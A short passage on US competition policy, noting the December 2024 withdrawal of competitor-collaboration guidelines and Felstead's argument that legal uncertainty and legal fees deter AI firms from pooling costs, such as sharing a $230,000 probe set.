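In the United States, the competition authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Felstead argues that legal uncertainty alone can deter useful cooperation, and suggests new guidance or a law based on existing protections for joint research. Those proposals concern AI developers, but deployers would need similar clarity. Even if a pool would probably win in court, it has to pay for lawyers first, and their fees could use up much of what ten firms save by sharing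 a $230,000 probe set.
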